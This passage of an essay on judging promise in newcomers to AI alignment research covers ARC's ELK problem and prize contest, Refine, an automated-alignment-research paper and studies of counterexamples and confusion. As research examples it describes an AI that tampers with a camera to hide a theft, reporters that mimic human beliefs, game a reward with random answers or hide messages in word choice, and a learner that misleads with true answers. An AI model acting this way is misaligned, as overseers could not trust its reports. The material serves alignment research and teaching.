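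Another commenter worried about how experts respond to newcomers. Suppose a newcomer proposes one idea after another, and an experienced researcher rejects each for a standard reason until the newcomer reaches something nobody has thought of. This might produce a valuable new idea, but if one of the standard reasons is wrong, the field needs somebody who can see the flaw, and a newcomer used to hearing ideas dismissed is unlikely to look for it. Wentworth answered that he gives the people he mentors very little feedback on their ideas, so that they don't get into the habit of deferring to him, and that he prefers them to practise on one another. The commenter's point still seems right. "Why exactly does everyone think this fails?" may be among the most valuable questions a newcomer can ask, and an impatient mentor could easily take it as a sign of ignorance.

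Four years later, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reported success with the most common of the supposedly bad ideas, using AI to do alignment research. The paper covered ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful). Five AI agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, spent about 30 minutes training a small model with it, checked the model's scores on several public benchmarks, and tried again. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

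Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers, who had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average, to spend up to eight hours devising a method. They submitted ideas for seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison favoured the agents, because their best method came from roughly 150 attempts and the researchers could not revise their ideas.

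This settles part of the argument between Wentworth and Hubinger. AI can help align AI when somebody has already defined the failure and found a way to measure it, so anyone who thought in 2022 that the whole direction was hopeless was wrong about that much. But Wentworth objected that many such plans break as soon as something unexpected happens, and Chen and colleagues grant that their agents have nothing to work with when a failure is too new or rare to have a benchmark. Bowkis and colleagues describe a worse possibility, in which AI researchers produce a convincing case that a system is safe, neither people nor AIs notice a critical error in it, and the developers go ahead. Success on measurable failures is little evidence of how likely that is.

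Chen and colleagues began 30 runs from a human researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30, and the two sets did about equally well. The team had already chosen which failure to reduce and checked the benchmarks before any run began, so the comparison tested human solutions, not human questions. Because the human solutions added little, mentors have one more reason to distinguish newcomers who ask questions from those who propose solutions.

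The experiment also offers some evidence on whether unusual ideas are better. Left alone, the agents settled on much the same type of method for each failure, and 98% of their sycophancy methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. When the team accepted only methods that an AI judge rated as novel enough, the winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power-seeking. The experienced researchers' ideas scored 36 and 41, slightly below even the agents' original scores. In longer simulated conversations, the more novel method did much better on power-seeking but worse on sycophancy. Two cases are thin evidence, but they don't support the assumption that stranger ideas are better.

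### Refine's search for new agendas

Adam Shimi thought newcomers' work was so alike partly because of mentoring. People who learn the field from an established researcher also learn that researcher's way of seeing the problem, and then find it hard to explore a very different approach. Refine, which Shimi ran for three months in 2022 at the London company Conjecture, was meant to avoid this. Participants spent two weeks on the history and philosophy of science and on how to reason about alignment, then ten weeks proposing ideas, discussing their flaws and writing them up. Shimi commented on everyone's ideas but did not assign topics.

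*What I Learned Running Refine* (Shimi, 2022) describes Refine's goal as creating more conceptual researchers with radically different agendas of their own, comparable to Wentworth, Christiano and a few others. Shimi looked for very resourceful people whose ways of thinking were unusual for the field. Of the five participants, two had already worked closely with the alignment field, two had thought a lot about alignment on their own, and one was fairly new to it.

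By the end, two of the five were pursuing their own research bets, though these were not radically different from existing approaches. One was still developing a bet, one had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and one felt they needed to learn more before working on alignment directly. Shimi counted none of the five as meeting the target.

Looking back, Shimi listed four traits that a programme of this kind should select for much more strictly:

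- wanting to work on conceptual alignment as soon as possible;
- being able to bear the emotional and material difficulties of independent research;
- generating one's own ideas;
- being able to make mistakes and update.

Most participants did well on these four traits overall, but each needed to improve on at least one. Since nobody reached the target, the results can't show whether newcomers need all four, or which traits, if any, separate those who reach it from those who don't.

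Five people are also too few to show much about how rare success is. If one in ten could reach the target, all five would fail about 59% of the time. Even if one in three could, all five would fail about 13% of the time. Shimi also gave other reasons for the result. The programme had advertised mostly on websites and chat groups for effective altruists and rationalists, so it was never going to attract a linguist or a sociologist, and it should have made participants look for holes in models of alignment much earlier.

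The score of zero also combines two requirements, that a research bet be one's own and that it be unusual. The two participants with their own bets had done roughly what "asking one's own questions" means, but they missed the target because their bets weren't different enough from other people's. Shimi came to doubt the target as well, because training newcomers to find new directions leaves them with the hardest question, which is what would solve alignment.

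Refine could have shown whether experienced researchers agree about which newcomers' questions are good. Five of them, including Wentworth and Hubinger, had promised beforehand to judge the work of at least a few participants. Shimi reports that several alignment researchers thought participants had a deep understanding of the problem by the end, and that others were negative. He gives no ratings, so readers can't tell how far the judges agreed or whether they judged the same work.

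### One to four years

Perhaps three months was too short. In a LessWrong discussion, a newcomer to the field remarked that even people with the potential for original work on alignment may not see it in themselves. Someone, probably Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, replied in agreement and suggested that the obvious way to test somebody's ability to contribute would be to pay them for one to four years of investigation from scratch. This would be expensive for everyone involved.

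The reply also described a less demanding plan. Its author had suggested to perhaps ten people that they take an ordinary job, spend five hours a week thinking about alignment from first principles, write about it, and do more if they seemed to be making progress. The author did not know whether this had worked for anyone, except perhaps a few people who ended up at MIRI, and suspected that in practice people adopt their employer's opinions and lose the drive to investigate for themselves. Many others notice fairly soon that they are not making progress and give up, though the author thought some of the work probably takes perseverance.

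Benson-Tilsen's range of one to four years is an estimate of how long a fair trial should last, and Wentworth's five years is an estimate of how long a typical newcomer takes to become useful. Neither rests on systematic data, but both are far longer than a ten-week fellowship and longer than most of the six-to-twelve-month extensions that MATS offers. If either is roughly right, a mentor who wants to see a good original question before the programme ends is mostly selecting people who started thinking about the subject years ago.

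### Art students and 27 objects

Starting in 1963, Getzels and Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi, then at the University of Chicago, measured something close to this signal in students at the School of the Art Institute of Chicago and then followed them for years (Freeman, 2009, *The Artists Project*). In the best-known part of the study, 31 students went one at a time into a studio with 27 objects, including a bunch of grapes, a steel gearshift and a glass prism. Each student had an hour to choose some of the objects, arrange them on a table and draw them (Sawyer, *The 1960s Art School Experiment That Redefined Creativity*).

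About half the students chose objects quickly, sketched an outline and spent the rest of the hour finishing it. The others picked objects up, turned them over, rearranged them, changed materials, and erased and started again, in some cases for 50 minutes. Getzels and Csikszentmihalyi called this second approach problem finding, because those students were still deciding what the drawing should be about. Art experts rated the problem finders' drawings as more original.

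Five years after the students graduated, the researchers traced 27 of them and asked about gallery shows, dealers, sales, museums and other work in art. Those who had spent more of their effort finding the problem were far more successful. Of the 11 who had done this least, eight had left art.

That is the best evidence that a short observation of how people approach an open task can predict what they do years later, but the study was small. About half of all the students had given up art by then, according to *Problem finding in art*, an account from HKU, a Dutch arts university. If that means 13 or 14 of the 27, then five or six of the other 16 had also left. If problem finding had nothing to do with staying in art, finding eight or more of those who left among the lowest 11 would still happen by chance between 4% and 8% of the time.

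Accounts of the study also differ. HKU says the researchers traced all 31 students, while Sawyer says they traced 27. edCircuit dates the follow-up to seven years after the experiment, which would fit five years after graduation if the students drew their pictures two years before graduating. It also reports another follow-up eleven years later with the same result. All the accounts agree on the direction of the findings. HKU also reports that Moore reproduced them in 1985 with middle-school writers.

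Gallery shows and sales measure recognition, much as jobs and publications do for alignment researchers. The judges who liked original drawings may have had the same taste as the dealers who later sold the artists' work. If so, the study partly shows that the art world rewards a particular style. Mentors' help with funding can similarly make outcomes for alignment newcomers harder to interpret.

The task differs from theory in a more important way. Every art student could see and handle all 27 objects from the first minute, but a newcomer to alignment may need most of a programme to learn what the objects are, as Dovetail's estimate of six weeks out of ten suggests. Until then, it can be hard to tell whether somebody who keeps rearranging a problem is exploring it or just doesn't understand it. Time is another difference. The student who explored for 50 minutes still had ten left to draw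 something the critics could rate. A theory fellow who spent the same share of a ten-week programme choosing a question would still be choosing in the ninth week, long after the research plan was due, and would have little to show anybody deciding on an extension.

### What a few weeks can show

Within a few weeks, a mentor can see whether a newcomer takes a problem as given or starts to change it. To make this easier to see, mentors could borrow from the art study and give every fellow in a group the same loosely stated problem instead of a fully specified project. The problem would leave something important open, such as what the trust is for, and after two weeks the mentors would compare the fellows' questions. No published account describes anyone trying this with alignment newcomers, so its value is a guess.

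Such a comparison should rely more on conversation than on written lists. The reader who wrote 15 corrigibility principles in 2022 thought that a capable writer using GPT-3 could expand them to ten times the length in a few hours to a few days. Today's language models need far less help, and Chen and colleagues had to require that the concept behind each submission be the researcher's own. In conversation, it's harder to borrow an answer to "how did you come to this question, and what would you do differently if the answer were no?"

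A mentor can't tell in that time whether the question is a good one. Christiano and Yudkowsky had both worked on alignment for years, yet they disagreed about whether a list of corrigibility principles was worth writing. A mentor's opinion of a newcomer's question therefore partly reflects the mentor's own taste, and a second mentor from another research tradition may well disagree.

Silence is even harder to interpret. Some newcomers ask nothing because they have no questions, and others because they are still learning the subject or think it rude to challenge the project they were given. A mentor who assigns a fully specified problem on the first day gives newcomers no reason to ask anything else.

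## Finding counterexamples

A newcomer who takes the assigned problem exactly as given can still show promise by finding counterexamples, which are specific possible cases where a claim or proposal fails. Suppose the mentor on the trust project drafts a definition under which one learner may trust another once the other has answered a thousand checked questions correctly. A fellow describes a learner that answers correctly whenever a question is short enough for a person to check, and guesses otherwise. This learner meets the definition, but nobody should rely on its answers to long questions. Unless the mentor can rule the case out, the definition has to change.

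The fellow could instead have said that a track record seems a shaky basis for trust. That general doubt may well be right, but it applies to nearly every definition the mentor could write, so it doesn't help the mentor choose between them. A list of risks, such as the learner having out-of-date training data or somebody hacking it, is more specific, but it doesn't show whether the definition would rule out these failures.

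Skill at finding counterexamples can be hard to tell from habitual fault-finding, because someone who objects to everything will sometimes be right. The difference tends to show when the mentor responds to an objection. A fellow with a specific counterexample in mind can add detail to it or admit that it doesn't work, whereas a habitual fault-finder moves on to another objection.

### The guarded diamond

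*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) made this kind of exchange into an explicit research method. The paper studies ELK, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows. It uses the example of the SmartVault, an imaginary building that protects a diamond with so many sensors and moving parts that only an AI can operate them well.

One part of the AI, the predictor, takes in the camera's video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI carries out the actions whose video they rate highest. But suppose one sequence of actions lets a thief take the diamond and tampers with the camera so that it keeps showing the diamond on its pedestal. People will rate that video highly too. The predictor must in some sense contain information about the tampering, or it could not have predicted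 the video correctly. So Christiano and colleagues add a second part, the reporter, which can use the predictor's internal workings to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

A builder proposes ways to train the reporter, and a breaker looks for cases where they fail. The simplest proposal is to train the reporter only on situations that people fully understand, and hope it also answers honestly about situations they don't.

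To find a counterexample to this, the breaker first describes how the predictor and the people might think. Both could use a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by their dependencies. The people's network might have one variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" and "in a robber's pack". The predictor's might have a variable for what occupies each point in space. The builder hopes for a reporter that finds the points the diamond occupies and translates them into the people's terms. Christiano and colleagues call this reporter the direct translator.

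The breaker then describes a different reporter, the human simulator, which works out what a person watching the predicted video would believe and gives that as its answer. People are right about every situation in the training data, so the two reporters give the same answers there and get the same scores. If people had made a few mistakes, the human simulator would score higher because it would copy those mistakes. But when the AI finds a kind of tampering that people cannot see, the human simulator answers that the diamond is safe.

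A full round of the game has five steps:

1. The builder proposes a way to train the reporter.
2. The breaker describes a possible world in which the training might fail.
3. The builder says which reporter the training ought to produce in that world.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that it could produce instead.
5. The builder can argue that the breaker's world is implausible, for example by asking for more details until two of them conflict.

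If the builder's argument holds, the breaker must find another case. Otherwise, the builder needs a new strategy that handles the case where the last one failed. For example, the builder might next ask a trusted person to operate the vault and try to fool the people watching. Suppose a person could think of a hundred weaknesses in the camera. The operator uses one that the observers don't think of, so they conclude that nobody tampered with the camera. The operator knows what happened and can label the example correctly, so a reporter that copies the observers gives the wrong answer on it. The breaker replies with a reporter that checks all hundred weaknesses, as a very patient person would. It makes no avoidable mistakes in training, but still misses tampering that relies on physics no person understands.

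Christiano and colleagues also set conditions for the breaker to win. The breaker has to argue that the AI understands the question, that its answer is unambiguously wrong, and that it knows the answer is wrong. A convincing fake diamond meets all three because the AI can predict how people use words such as "diamond" and "still in the room", the real diamond is plainly somewhere else, and the AI expects the fake to appear on camera. But if a thief had only chipped the diamond, people could argue about whether it was still there, so the case wouldn't count.

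The breaker does not have to show that the counterexample is likely. Christiano and colleagues want a method that works in the worst case, because one that depends on people outwitting AI could fail soon after AI overtakes them, perhaps without much warning. This standard also speeds up their work, since they can reject an idea on paper without waiting for an experiment. The quick feedback helps newcomers and their mentors, because mistakes in this field usually take a long time to correct.

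Christiano and colleagues accept that no real AI will be a tidy Bayes net, but reply that such an AI is possible and that it would be odd for a good training method to work on messy AIs and fail on a tidy one. They also expect messiness to make honest reporting harder, if anything.

### Rewarding varied answers

In another proposal, the builder rewards reporters for giving more varied answers. Two situations can produce the same video even though the diamond is safe in one and, in the other, a thief has taken it and faked the picture. A human simulator gives the same answer in both because a person would see no difference, whereas the direct translator gives different answers.

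The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* (2022) gives a counterexample. The predictor's internal state differs between the two situations, and a reporter can use that state as a random seed, an arbitrary number a program uses to generate random choices. The reporter works out which situations a person would think possible after seeing the video, uses the seed to pick one, and answers as if it were real.

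To see why this defeats the proposal, suppose that 200 situations produce the same reassuring video and that a thief has taken the diamond in 20 of them. Suppose also that a person who saw the video would put the chance of a theft at 10%. The direct translator reports exactly those 20 thefts. The seeded reporter also reports about 20 but picks them at random, so only about two are real and it misses about 18. Its answers vary as much as the direct translator's, so it earns the same reward. If simulating a person is much easier than translating the predictor's knowledge, the seeded reporter is also simpler and faster than the direct translator, and training may well produce it instead.

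The objection that the AI might find some way to game the reward is right but less useful, because it doesn't describe the reporter that games the reward or explain why training would produce it. A builder who heard it would not know what to change, whereas the random seed example shows that the answers must carry information about what happened as well as vary.

A specific counterexample must also be one that training could plausibly produce. A breaker could describe a reporter that answers correctly except in 2022, when it always says "banana". A footnote reproduced in Karnofsky's *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* (2022) dismisses this case because ordinary regularisation, meaning training that favours simpler models, would probably prevent it. The rule about 2022 makes the reporter more complicated without improving its score. The human simulator and the seeded reporter are much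 more worrying because they could be simpler than the honest reporter and score just as well.

The builder might next propose rewarding answers that help another AI with some task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state, since random answers would seem useless for this. But the reporter could pass hidden information to the other AI through its choice of words, for example by writing "quite" instead of "very". ARC thought this trick would almost always be available, so it gave only an honourable mention to proposals that the trick defeated.

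To stop the reporter from hiding information in its answers, some entrants allowed only a few possible answers and required them to be consistent with one another. The breaker then had to assume that the reporter could still hide information in details that the other answers don't determine, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. ARC considered this a substantial extra assumption and awarded these proposals prizes. A newcomer's counterexample can be judged similarly, by how little it assumes.

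### A contest with 197 proposals

In January and February 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) paid people to play this game. Karnofsky, who was on ARC's board, wrote that the contest was mostly a way to find potential hires. ARC, which then consisted of Christiano and Xu, worried that good candidates were ruling themselves out because they overestimated how much experience they needed. According to ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, another major purpose was to help people understand the problem well enough to start contributing.

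To win, an entrant had to propose a training strategy that survived every counterexample ARC had listed, so that the breaker would need a new one. In the listed counterexamples, for example, the honest translation could be arbitrarily complicated, and some kinds of tampering could not be revealed by any further action. ARC offered $5,000 for any proposal that met this standard, even one it had already thought of, and up to $50,000 for one that was new to it and either seemed promising enough or took a new idea to break.

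ARC received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, a total of $274,000. The 32 prizes averaged about $7,800, and nobody won the top amount on offer. Sam Marks received one of the largest prizes, $20,000, in the first round, according to *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. ARC later listed Marks as the only winner for the idea that a small change in the world should change the reporter's answers only a little.

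Suppose a thief repeatedly puts a screen showing fake footage in front of the camera, taking one second the first time, half a second the next, then a quarter, and so on. On the tenth attempt the screen goes up between two camera frames, so a person watching notices nothing. A human simulator reports a theft on the first nine attempts and a safe diamond on the tenth, while an honest reporter gives nearly the same answer about the ninth and tenth.

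ARC's counterexample is a predictor that stores its knowledge as sentences. Adding the word "not" barely changes a sentence but can greatly change what it describes. An honest reporter would therefore have to change its answers abruptly after tiny changes in the predictor's state, so a penalty for abrupt changes would penalize honesty. The counterexample defeats any formula that measures change by what happens inside the predictor.

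The number and quality of the submissions surprised ARC, and a few contained tricks or counterexamples it had not seen. But most explored approaches it had already considered, and ARC wrote that it had underestimated how much the proposals would converge. Of the 29 people or teams in its list of winners (counting Karnofsky twice because he appears under two ideas), 16 had proposed making the reporter useful to another AI.

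When newcomers choose their own questions, a mentor can learn little about any of them from such similarity. That was less of a problem here, because ARC had set the question and its counterexamples ruled out many of the possible answers. Someone who worked through those constraints and arrived at ARC's own idea had reasoned well, even if the idea was useless to ARC. Paying for repeated ideas made sense if ARC wanted to find capable people.

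ARC also warned that not winning a prize "isn't a consistent signal about the value of a proposal". Proposals with interesting ideas could fail if one listed counterexample defeated them. ARC had made many fuzzy judgment calls, its standards had shifted slightly between the two halves of the contest, and it did not plan to correct mistakes. It also reserved the right to publish new counterexamples during the contest, which later entries would have to survive as well, so an idea that was good enough in early January might not have been in February.

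The contest was also only partly a test of finding counterexamples. Entrants mostly proposed strategies, and ARC looked for the counterexamples. Entrants could also earn money for a new counterexample, and proposing a good strategy requires anticipating objections, but ARC had already written down the most important ones. A mentor who wants to see whether a newcomer can find counterexamples should describe a plausible strategy without mentioning its known flaws and ask how it could fail. ELK would now be a poor choice because the main proposals and their counterexamples are public.

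### Five hours to learn, one hour to propose

Several commenters on Karnofsky's post reported how long they took. Rohin Shah, an experienced alignment researcher, spent about five hours becoming very familiar with the ELK report, then one hour producing a proposal and a counterexample to it. Shah called the result rough, and Christiano later clarified it considerably.

Shah proposed letting people consult sensors that nobody had installed. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) could install randomly chosen sensors in the vault and train a model to predict a sensor's readings from a description of it. People could then ask what many other sensors would have shown, and might notice tampering that the real camera missed. ARC's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* credits Shah with both the idea and a counterexample. One problem it describes is that every sensor in the training data was real.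 A model that understands the world well may infer which sensors are in the vault, and treat a description of any other as a sign that something odd happened to its data. Its predictions would then not show what the imaginary sensor would have seen.

| Person | Background | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shah | Long experience of machine learning and alignment | About 6 hours | A proposal and its counterexample |
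| Karnofsky | Almost no formal technical training, but many conversations with Christiano | 20 to 30 hours | Would have won $15,000 if eligible |
| Ben West, a manager at the Centre for Effective Altruism | Some machine learning, no technical safety research | About a working week | Got past the listed counterexamples to one type of strategy, but a very similar one defeated the result |
| Cotra, co-author of the ELK report | Computer science degree | About 20 hours (an estimate) | Even odds of winning $5,000 |

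These accounts come from four volunteers, and one is a forecast, so they are a poor guide to what a typical newcomer would do. But they suggest that a mentor could see a newcomer's attempt at this kind of problem in the first week or two of a fellowship. Xu said that someone with a degree in mathematics or computer science who was new to alignment would seem a "pretty good fit" if they produced a decent proposal after about thirty hours, with ten for reading, ten for clearing up confusions and ten for devising the proposal. Xu expected many existing researchers to need less than an hour.

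Xu added that the converse doesn't hold, since somebody might be a good alignment researcher and still fail to produce a proposal in that time. This matters to mentors because they easily remember a quick counterexample, and may form an unjustified bad impression of a fellow who finds none in the first fortnight. Prior knowledge could explain much of the difference. Shah felt that the hour spent devising a proposal had required little specialist background, but that understanding the report and finding the counterexample had required a lot. This is one person's impression, but it fits the fact that people have to know what training methods do before they can imagine how those methods could go wrong.

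### What became of the winners

If finding counterexamples predicts good research, people who did well in the contest should have gone on to do better work than those who did badly. ARC published the winners' names, but their later work is weak evidence if they were already doing alignment research before the contest. Abram Demski, for example, won with a proposal to test the reporter by changing the predictor's internal state and seeing whether the reporter's other answers still made sense. He published an essay on the builder and breaker method that September, but in it he mentions having compared two leading researchers' alignment plans a year earlier.

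Other winners also had a head start. Christiano and colleagues thank Carl Shulman and Karnofsky, who are both on the winners' list, for discussions about the ELK report. Ramana Kumar and John Maxwell also won, receiving smaller prizes for strategies they had proposed before ARC announced the contest. If these people later did good research, that would be weak evidence that the contest could identify promising newcomers.

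Looking up the other winners would run into survivorship bias, because those who stayed in alignment research have papers and job titles that are easy to find, while those who left are easy to overlook. As with MATS fellows, a fair check would also have to include the people who weren't chosen. Fifteen winners now doing good alignment research would be impressive if one in ten unsuccessful entrants did too, but not if half of them did. The unsuccessful entrants are even harder to find than the winners who left, because ARC did not publish all the submissions.

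The contest may also have helped some people become researchers. One entrant invited a friend to Berkeley to work on ELK, and the friend moved there and later became a research resident at the AI company Anthropic. The entrant thought the contest had probably sped this up a lot but couldn't tell what would have happened without it. The money and recognition could have had a similar effect on prize winners.

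The Alignment Research Center (ARC) also changed its own research. It later described an open problem as central to its work on ELK: formalising the presumption of independence, which is roughly the habit of treating quantities as unrelated until there is a reason to think otherwise. That work involves finding a definition and proving things about it. Someone who was excellent at rounds of proposal and counterexample could be less suited to it, so even ARC's hiring decisions would be an imperfect measure of whether the contest had worked.

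### Two doctoral students and a conjecture about sixes

Mathematicians have used counterexamples for much longer, and researchers have watched some of them at work. For *Doctoral students' use of examples in evaluating and proving conjectures* (2008), Alcock and Inglis interviewed doctoral students for about an hour each, asking them to prove or refute unfamiliar conjectures. The conjectures concerned abundant numbers, whose divisors add up to more than twice the number. For example, the divisors of 12 add up to 28, more than twice 12. A perfect number's divisors add up to exactly twice the number, as the divisors of 6 add up to 12.

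Alcock and Inglis describe two of the eight interviews in detail. Both students had done very well as undergraduates and later completed their doctorates. The student they call Chris considered 28 different examples during the interview. The other, David, considered nine, and used them only to refute a conjecture or explain his reasoning to the interviewer.

One conjecture was that a number is abundant if and only if it is a multiple of 6. David almost immediately remembered that 6 is perfect, so not every multiple of 6 is abundant. He then asked for examples, looked at a card of them and picked out 20, which is abundant but not a multiple of 6. Chris tried 6 times 13, then looked at the factors of several perfect numbers, and then considered 1,200. He noticed 20 only after the interviewer pointed him back to the smallest abundant numbers, and he saw that 6 was an exception only when the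 interviewer asked about it.

On this evidence David was much better at finding counterexamples. But on the next conjecture, that multiplying a perfect number by any whole number gives an abundant one, he began a general proof and missed the simplest counterexample, multiplying by 1. He laughed when a question from the interviewer led him to it. Chris had restricted his argument early on to multipliers greater than 1, and later explained why 1 was an exception. A mentor who saw only one of these exchanges could easily have misjudged which student was stronger.

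Alcock and Inglis think the difference reflects two styles. David preferred to work with definitions and algebra, whereas Chris tried particular numbers to understand a conjecture, even when he already believed it was true. They present the two cases to show that such differences exist among able mathematicians, and don't claim that the two students are typical. That is reason enough for mentors not to require frequent use of examples. Some good theorists will find a flaw by trying many cases, and others by noticing that a step in the general argument doesn't follow.

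Studies of less experienced people also suggest that how someone uses examples matters more than how many they use. *A comparison between mathematicians' and students' use of examples* (2017) compared six mathematicians with 38 people ranging from middle-school pupils to undergraduates. Both groups used examples for broadly similar purposes, but the mathematicians were better at choosing an example that suited the purpose. In *Undergraduates' example use in proof construction*, Alcock and Weber similarly found that students in a proof-writing course who used examples ineffectively often had sensible reasons for trying them but carried out the strategy badly. If this is also true in alignment, a fellow who proposes ten weak counterexamples may have the right instinct and need practice. This fits Wentworth's view that newcomers mature faster when they look for holes in their own plans.

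### When nobody has agreed the rules

All these conjectures had clear answers. Once David pointed to 20, there was nothing to argue about. ELK is less clear-cut, but Christiano and colleagues kept to questions such as whether a diamond is in a room, so that people could agree when a reporter had failed. Much conceptual research starts before people agree on what counts as failure, and a newcomer who does well at ELK might struggle with it.

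Demski's *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* (2022) argues that the same method can also help with unclear concepts. "Deconfusion" is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's word for replacing vague ideas with ones precise enough to reason about. When a builder and breaker try to make an alignment plan more detailed, they keep running into words such as "agent", "values" and "optimization". If they have to define one of these words before they can agree on whether a case defeats the plan, that concept needs work.

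This happens easily in the trust project. Suppose a learner gives only true answers but chooses them so that people draw false conclusions. One person thinks this plainly breaks a definition of trust based on accuracy, and another thinks the definition is fine and the people should ask better questions. Under ELK's rules the breaker wouldn't have won, because the failure is ambiguous. But the case could be the most useful one anybody suggests that month, since it shows that the definition doesn't settle whether trust requires true answers or true beliefs. Alcock and Inglis cite a description by the mathematics educator Michener in which counterexamples not only show that a statement is false but also "sharpen distinctions between concepts".

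Demski also suggests that a good counterexample challenges the central idea of a proposal and rules out as many similar proposals as possible. If the breaker can offer only a small technical objection, that may be a good sign for the proposal, because it suggests that the breaker finds the overall plan believable and wants more detail. A mentor who hears a fellow raise a tiny flaw in a definition should ask whether the fellow thinks the definition is otherwise sound. The fellow may be ready to help repair it, or may have a larger worry that they can't yet express.

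In the comments, a reader objected that the method encourages people to treat each speculative danger as certain, and so to abandon simple approaches and search for a solution in an ever smaller and stranger set of possibilities. The reader's example was training an AI by rewarding it for approaching a diamond. A breaker can point out that the AI might learn to pursue the reward signal instead. The reader would rather ask when this would happen and run experiments to find out than conclude that simple reward training can't work. Someone, apparently Demski, replied that the builder can make such arguments, and wondered whether the fault lay in how people apply the method.

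Both have a point. ARC claimed only that its counterexamples were possible, so a newcomer who treats them as predictions has misunderstood the exercise. But newcomers do make this mistake, and one who has spent a month on ELK may come to think that every idea fails. Demski notes that readers of alignment research often take a breaker's "what if" for a confident forecast. In a field with so few experiments, an idea wrongly rejected on paper may stay rejected for years.

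A mentor can check for this by asking a fellow who has found a counterexample to a proposal how likely it is to occur, what evidence would make it less worrying, and how they would change the proposal to survive it. A fellow whose counterexample was the learner that guesses at long questions might suggest testing it on long questions whose answers people already know from another source. But the learner might recognise those questions, and a fellow who points this out without being asked is already looking for counterexamples to their own repairs.

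## Noticing one's own confusion

People can often feel that something is wrong with an argument or explanation before they can give a counterexample. Noticing one's own confusion means recognizing this feeling and stopping to find out what caused it. LessWrong's *noticing confusion* describes the feeling as a "tiny note of discord" that arises when what people see differs from what they expected.

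The best-known example comes from Yudkowsky's *Your Strength as a Rationalist* (2007). Somebody in an online chatroom asked for advice about a friend with sudden chest pains. The friend had called an ambulance, but the paramedics had said it was nothing and left, and the pains were getting worse. This puzzled Yudkowsky, who had read that ambulance crews always took people to the emergency room for fear of lawsuits. But he also remembered doctors staying calm about symptoms that alarmed him, so he replied that if the paramedics saw no danger, there was none. His explanation felt "a little forced" to him. The person later reported that the friend had invented the story.

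Looking back, Yudkowsky thought he'd had all the information he needed. He had noticed the problem with the story, then explained it away. He should have taken the strained feeling as a sign that either his model or the story was false. He concluded that a model is useful because of what it cannot explain, since someone who can explain any story equally well learns nothing from hearing one.

A fellow who smooths over a forced step in an argument about trust can't count on anyone pointing out the mistake later.

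A reader objected that people remember the times they ignored a feeling that turned out to be right, and forget the times it was wrong. Someone who always expects the worst will occasionally be right, and may grow more confident each time. The criticism is fair, because the anecdote can't show how often such feelings point to a real problem. One LessWrong user who counted their own moments of confusion for some weeks reported that none of them turned out to be unimportant, but that user also decided which moments to count. Still, a fellow doesn't need the feeling to be right very often, because checking one step of an argument may take ten minutes.

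### What resembles it

Confusion differs from plain ignorance, in which nothing clashes. A fellow who has never heard of a Bayes net knows to look it up. D'Mello and Graesser's *Confusion* (2014) attributes confusion to new information that conflicts with what a person already knows or won't fit into it. To test this, D'Mello and Graesser had people study illustrated texts about how devices such as doorbells work. In some trials, the researchers then described a fault, such as a bell that gives a short ding and falls silent, and asked people to diagnose it. People reported more confusion in those trials than when they only had to understand the text.

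Someone who had no idea how a doorbell worked would not have expected it to sound any different, and the short ding would not have confused them. So newcomers may need to learn a good deal before they can be confused in a useful way, and one who seems untroubled in the second week may not know enough yet. Mentors can avoid this problem by starting with an argument in a subject the fellow already knows well.

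Surprise also differs from confusion. *Scaffolding for "Noticing Metacognition"* gives the example of being struck by lightning in a thunderstorm, which is surprising but not confusing, since everyone knows it can happen.

Professing uncertainty is easy to mistake for noticing confusion. A fellow who says "I'm probably missing something" after every explanation is being modest, but the remark doesn't point to any particular part of the explanation. Even "I notice that I am confused" can become a habit of speech. In *The phrase "I Notice That I Am Confused"*, Stevens (2024) complains of seeing it in many contexts that don't match its meaning. Stevens thinks people should use it when they pause and replay the last explanation they accepted, as a programmer steps through code to find a bug. A mentor who hears the phrase can ask which explanation the fellow is replaying.

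Some newcomers ask questions mainly to look engaged. A fellow who asks how the trust definition relates to some fashionable topic for this reason will probably accept any reasonable reply, whereas a confused fellow will check whether the reply resolves the conflict and may have to say, a little awkwardly, that it doesn't.

### What a mentor can see

The feeling itself is invisible, so a mentor has to infer it from behaviour:

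- **Stopping at a particular sentence.** The fellow says that they followed everything up to the word "therefore", which is much more informative than saying that the proof was hard.
- **Asking for a concrete case.** The fellow asks what the two learners would be predicting, and what each of them would have seen.
- **Restating a claim and finding the gap.** Halfway through putting the argument in their own words, the fellow finds that they have no reason for the next step.
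- **Coming back to an unresolved step.** A week later, the fellow raises the step again without a reminder, having tried to fix it.

The last of these is the hardest to fake. It also shows that the person acted on their confusion. *The Noetic Feeling of Confusion* points out that feeling confused can make people give up as well as investigate.

In *MATS Models*, Wentworth quotes the physicist Richard Feynman on a habit that makes it easier to notice when something doesn't fit. When mathematicians described a theorem to him, Feynman built an example in his head as they spoke. A set became a ball and two disjoint sets became two balls, which then changed colour or grew hair as the mathematicians added conditions. By the time they stated the theorem, he had a hairy green ball to compare it with, and if the theorem wasn't true of the ball, he said so. The habit can produce counterexamples to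 other people's claims, but it also helps earlier, while the listener is only trying to follow, because the example gives them an expectation that the next sentence can violate.

Wentworth turned noticing one's own confusion into an exercise. People pick a technical paper from a field they don't know, read the abstract, and pause after each sentence to sketch a concrete example of what they think the paper is about. They guess instead of looking up every unfamiliar term. A partner keeps complaining that the example isn't concrete enough, and Wentworth found that practically everyone is too polite in this role.

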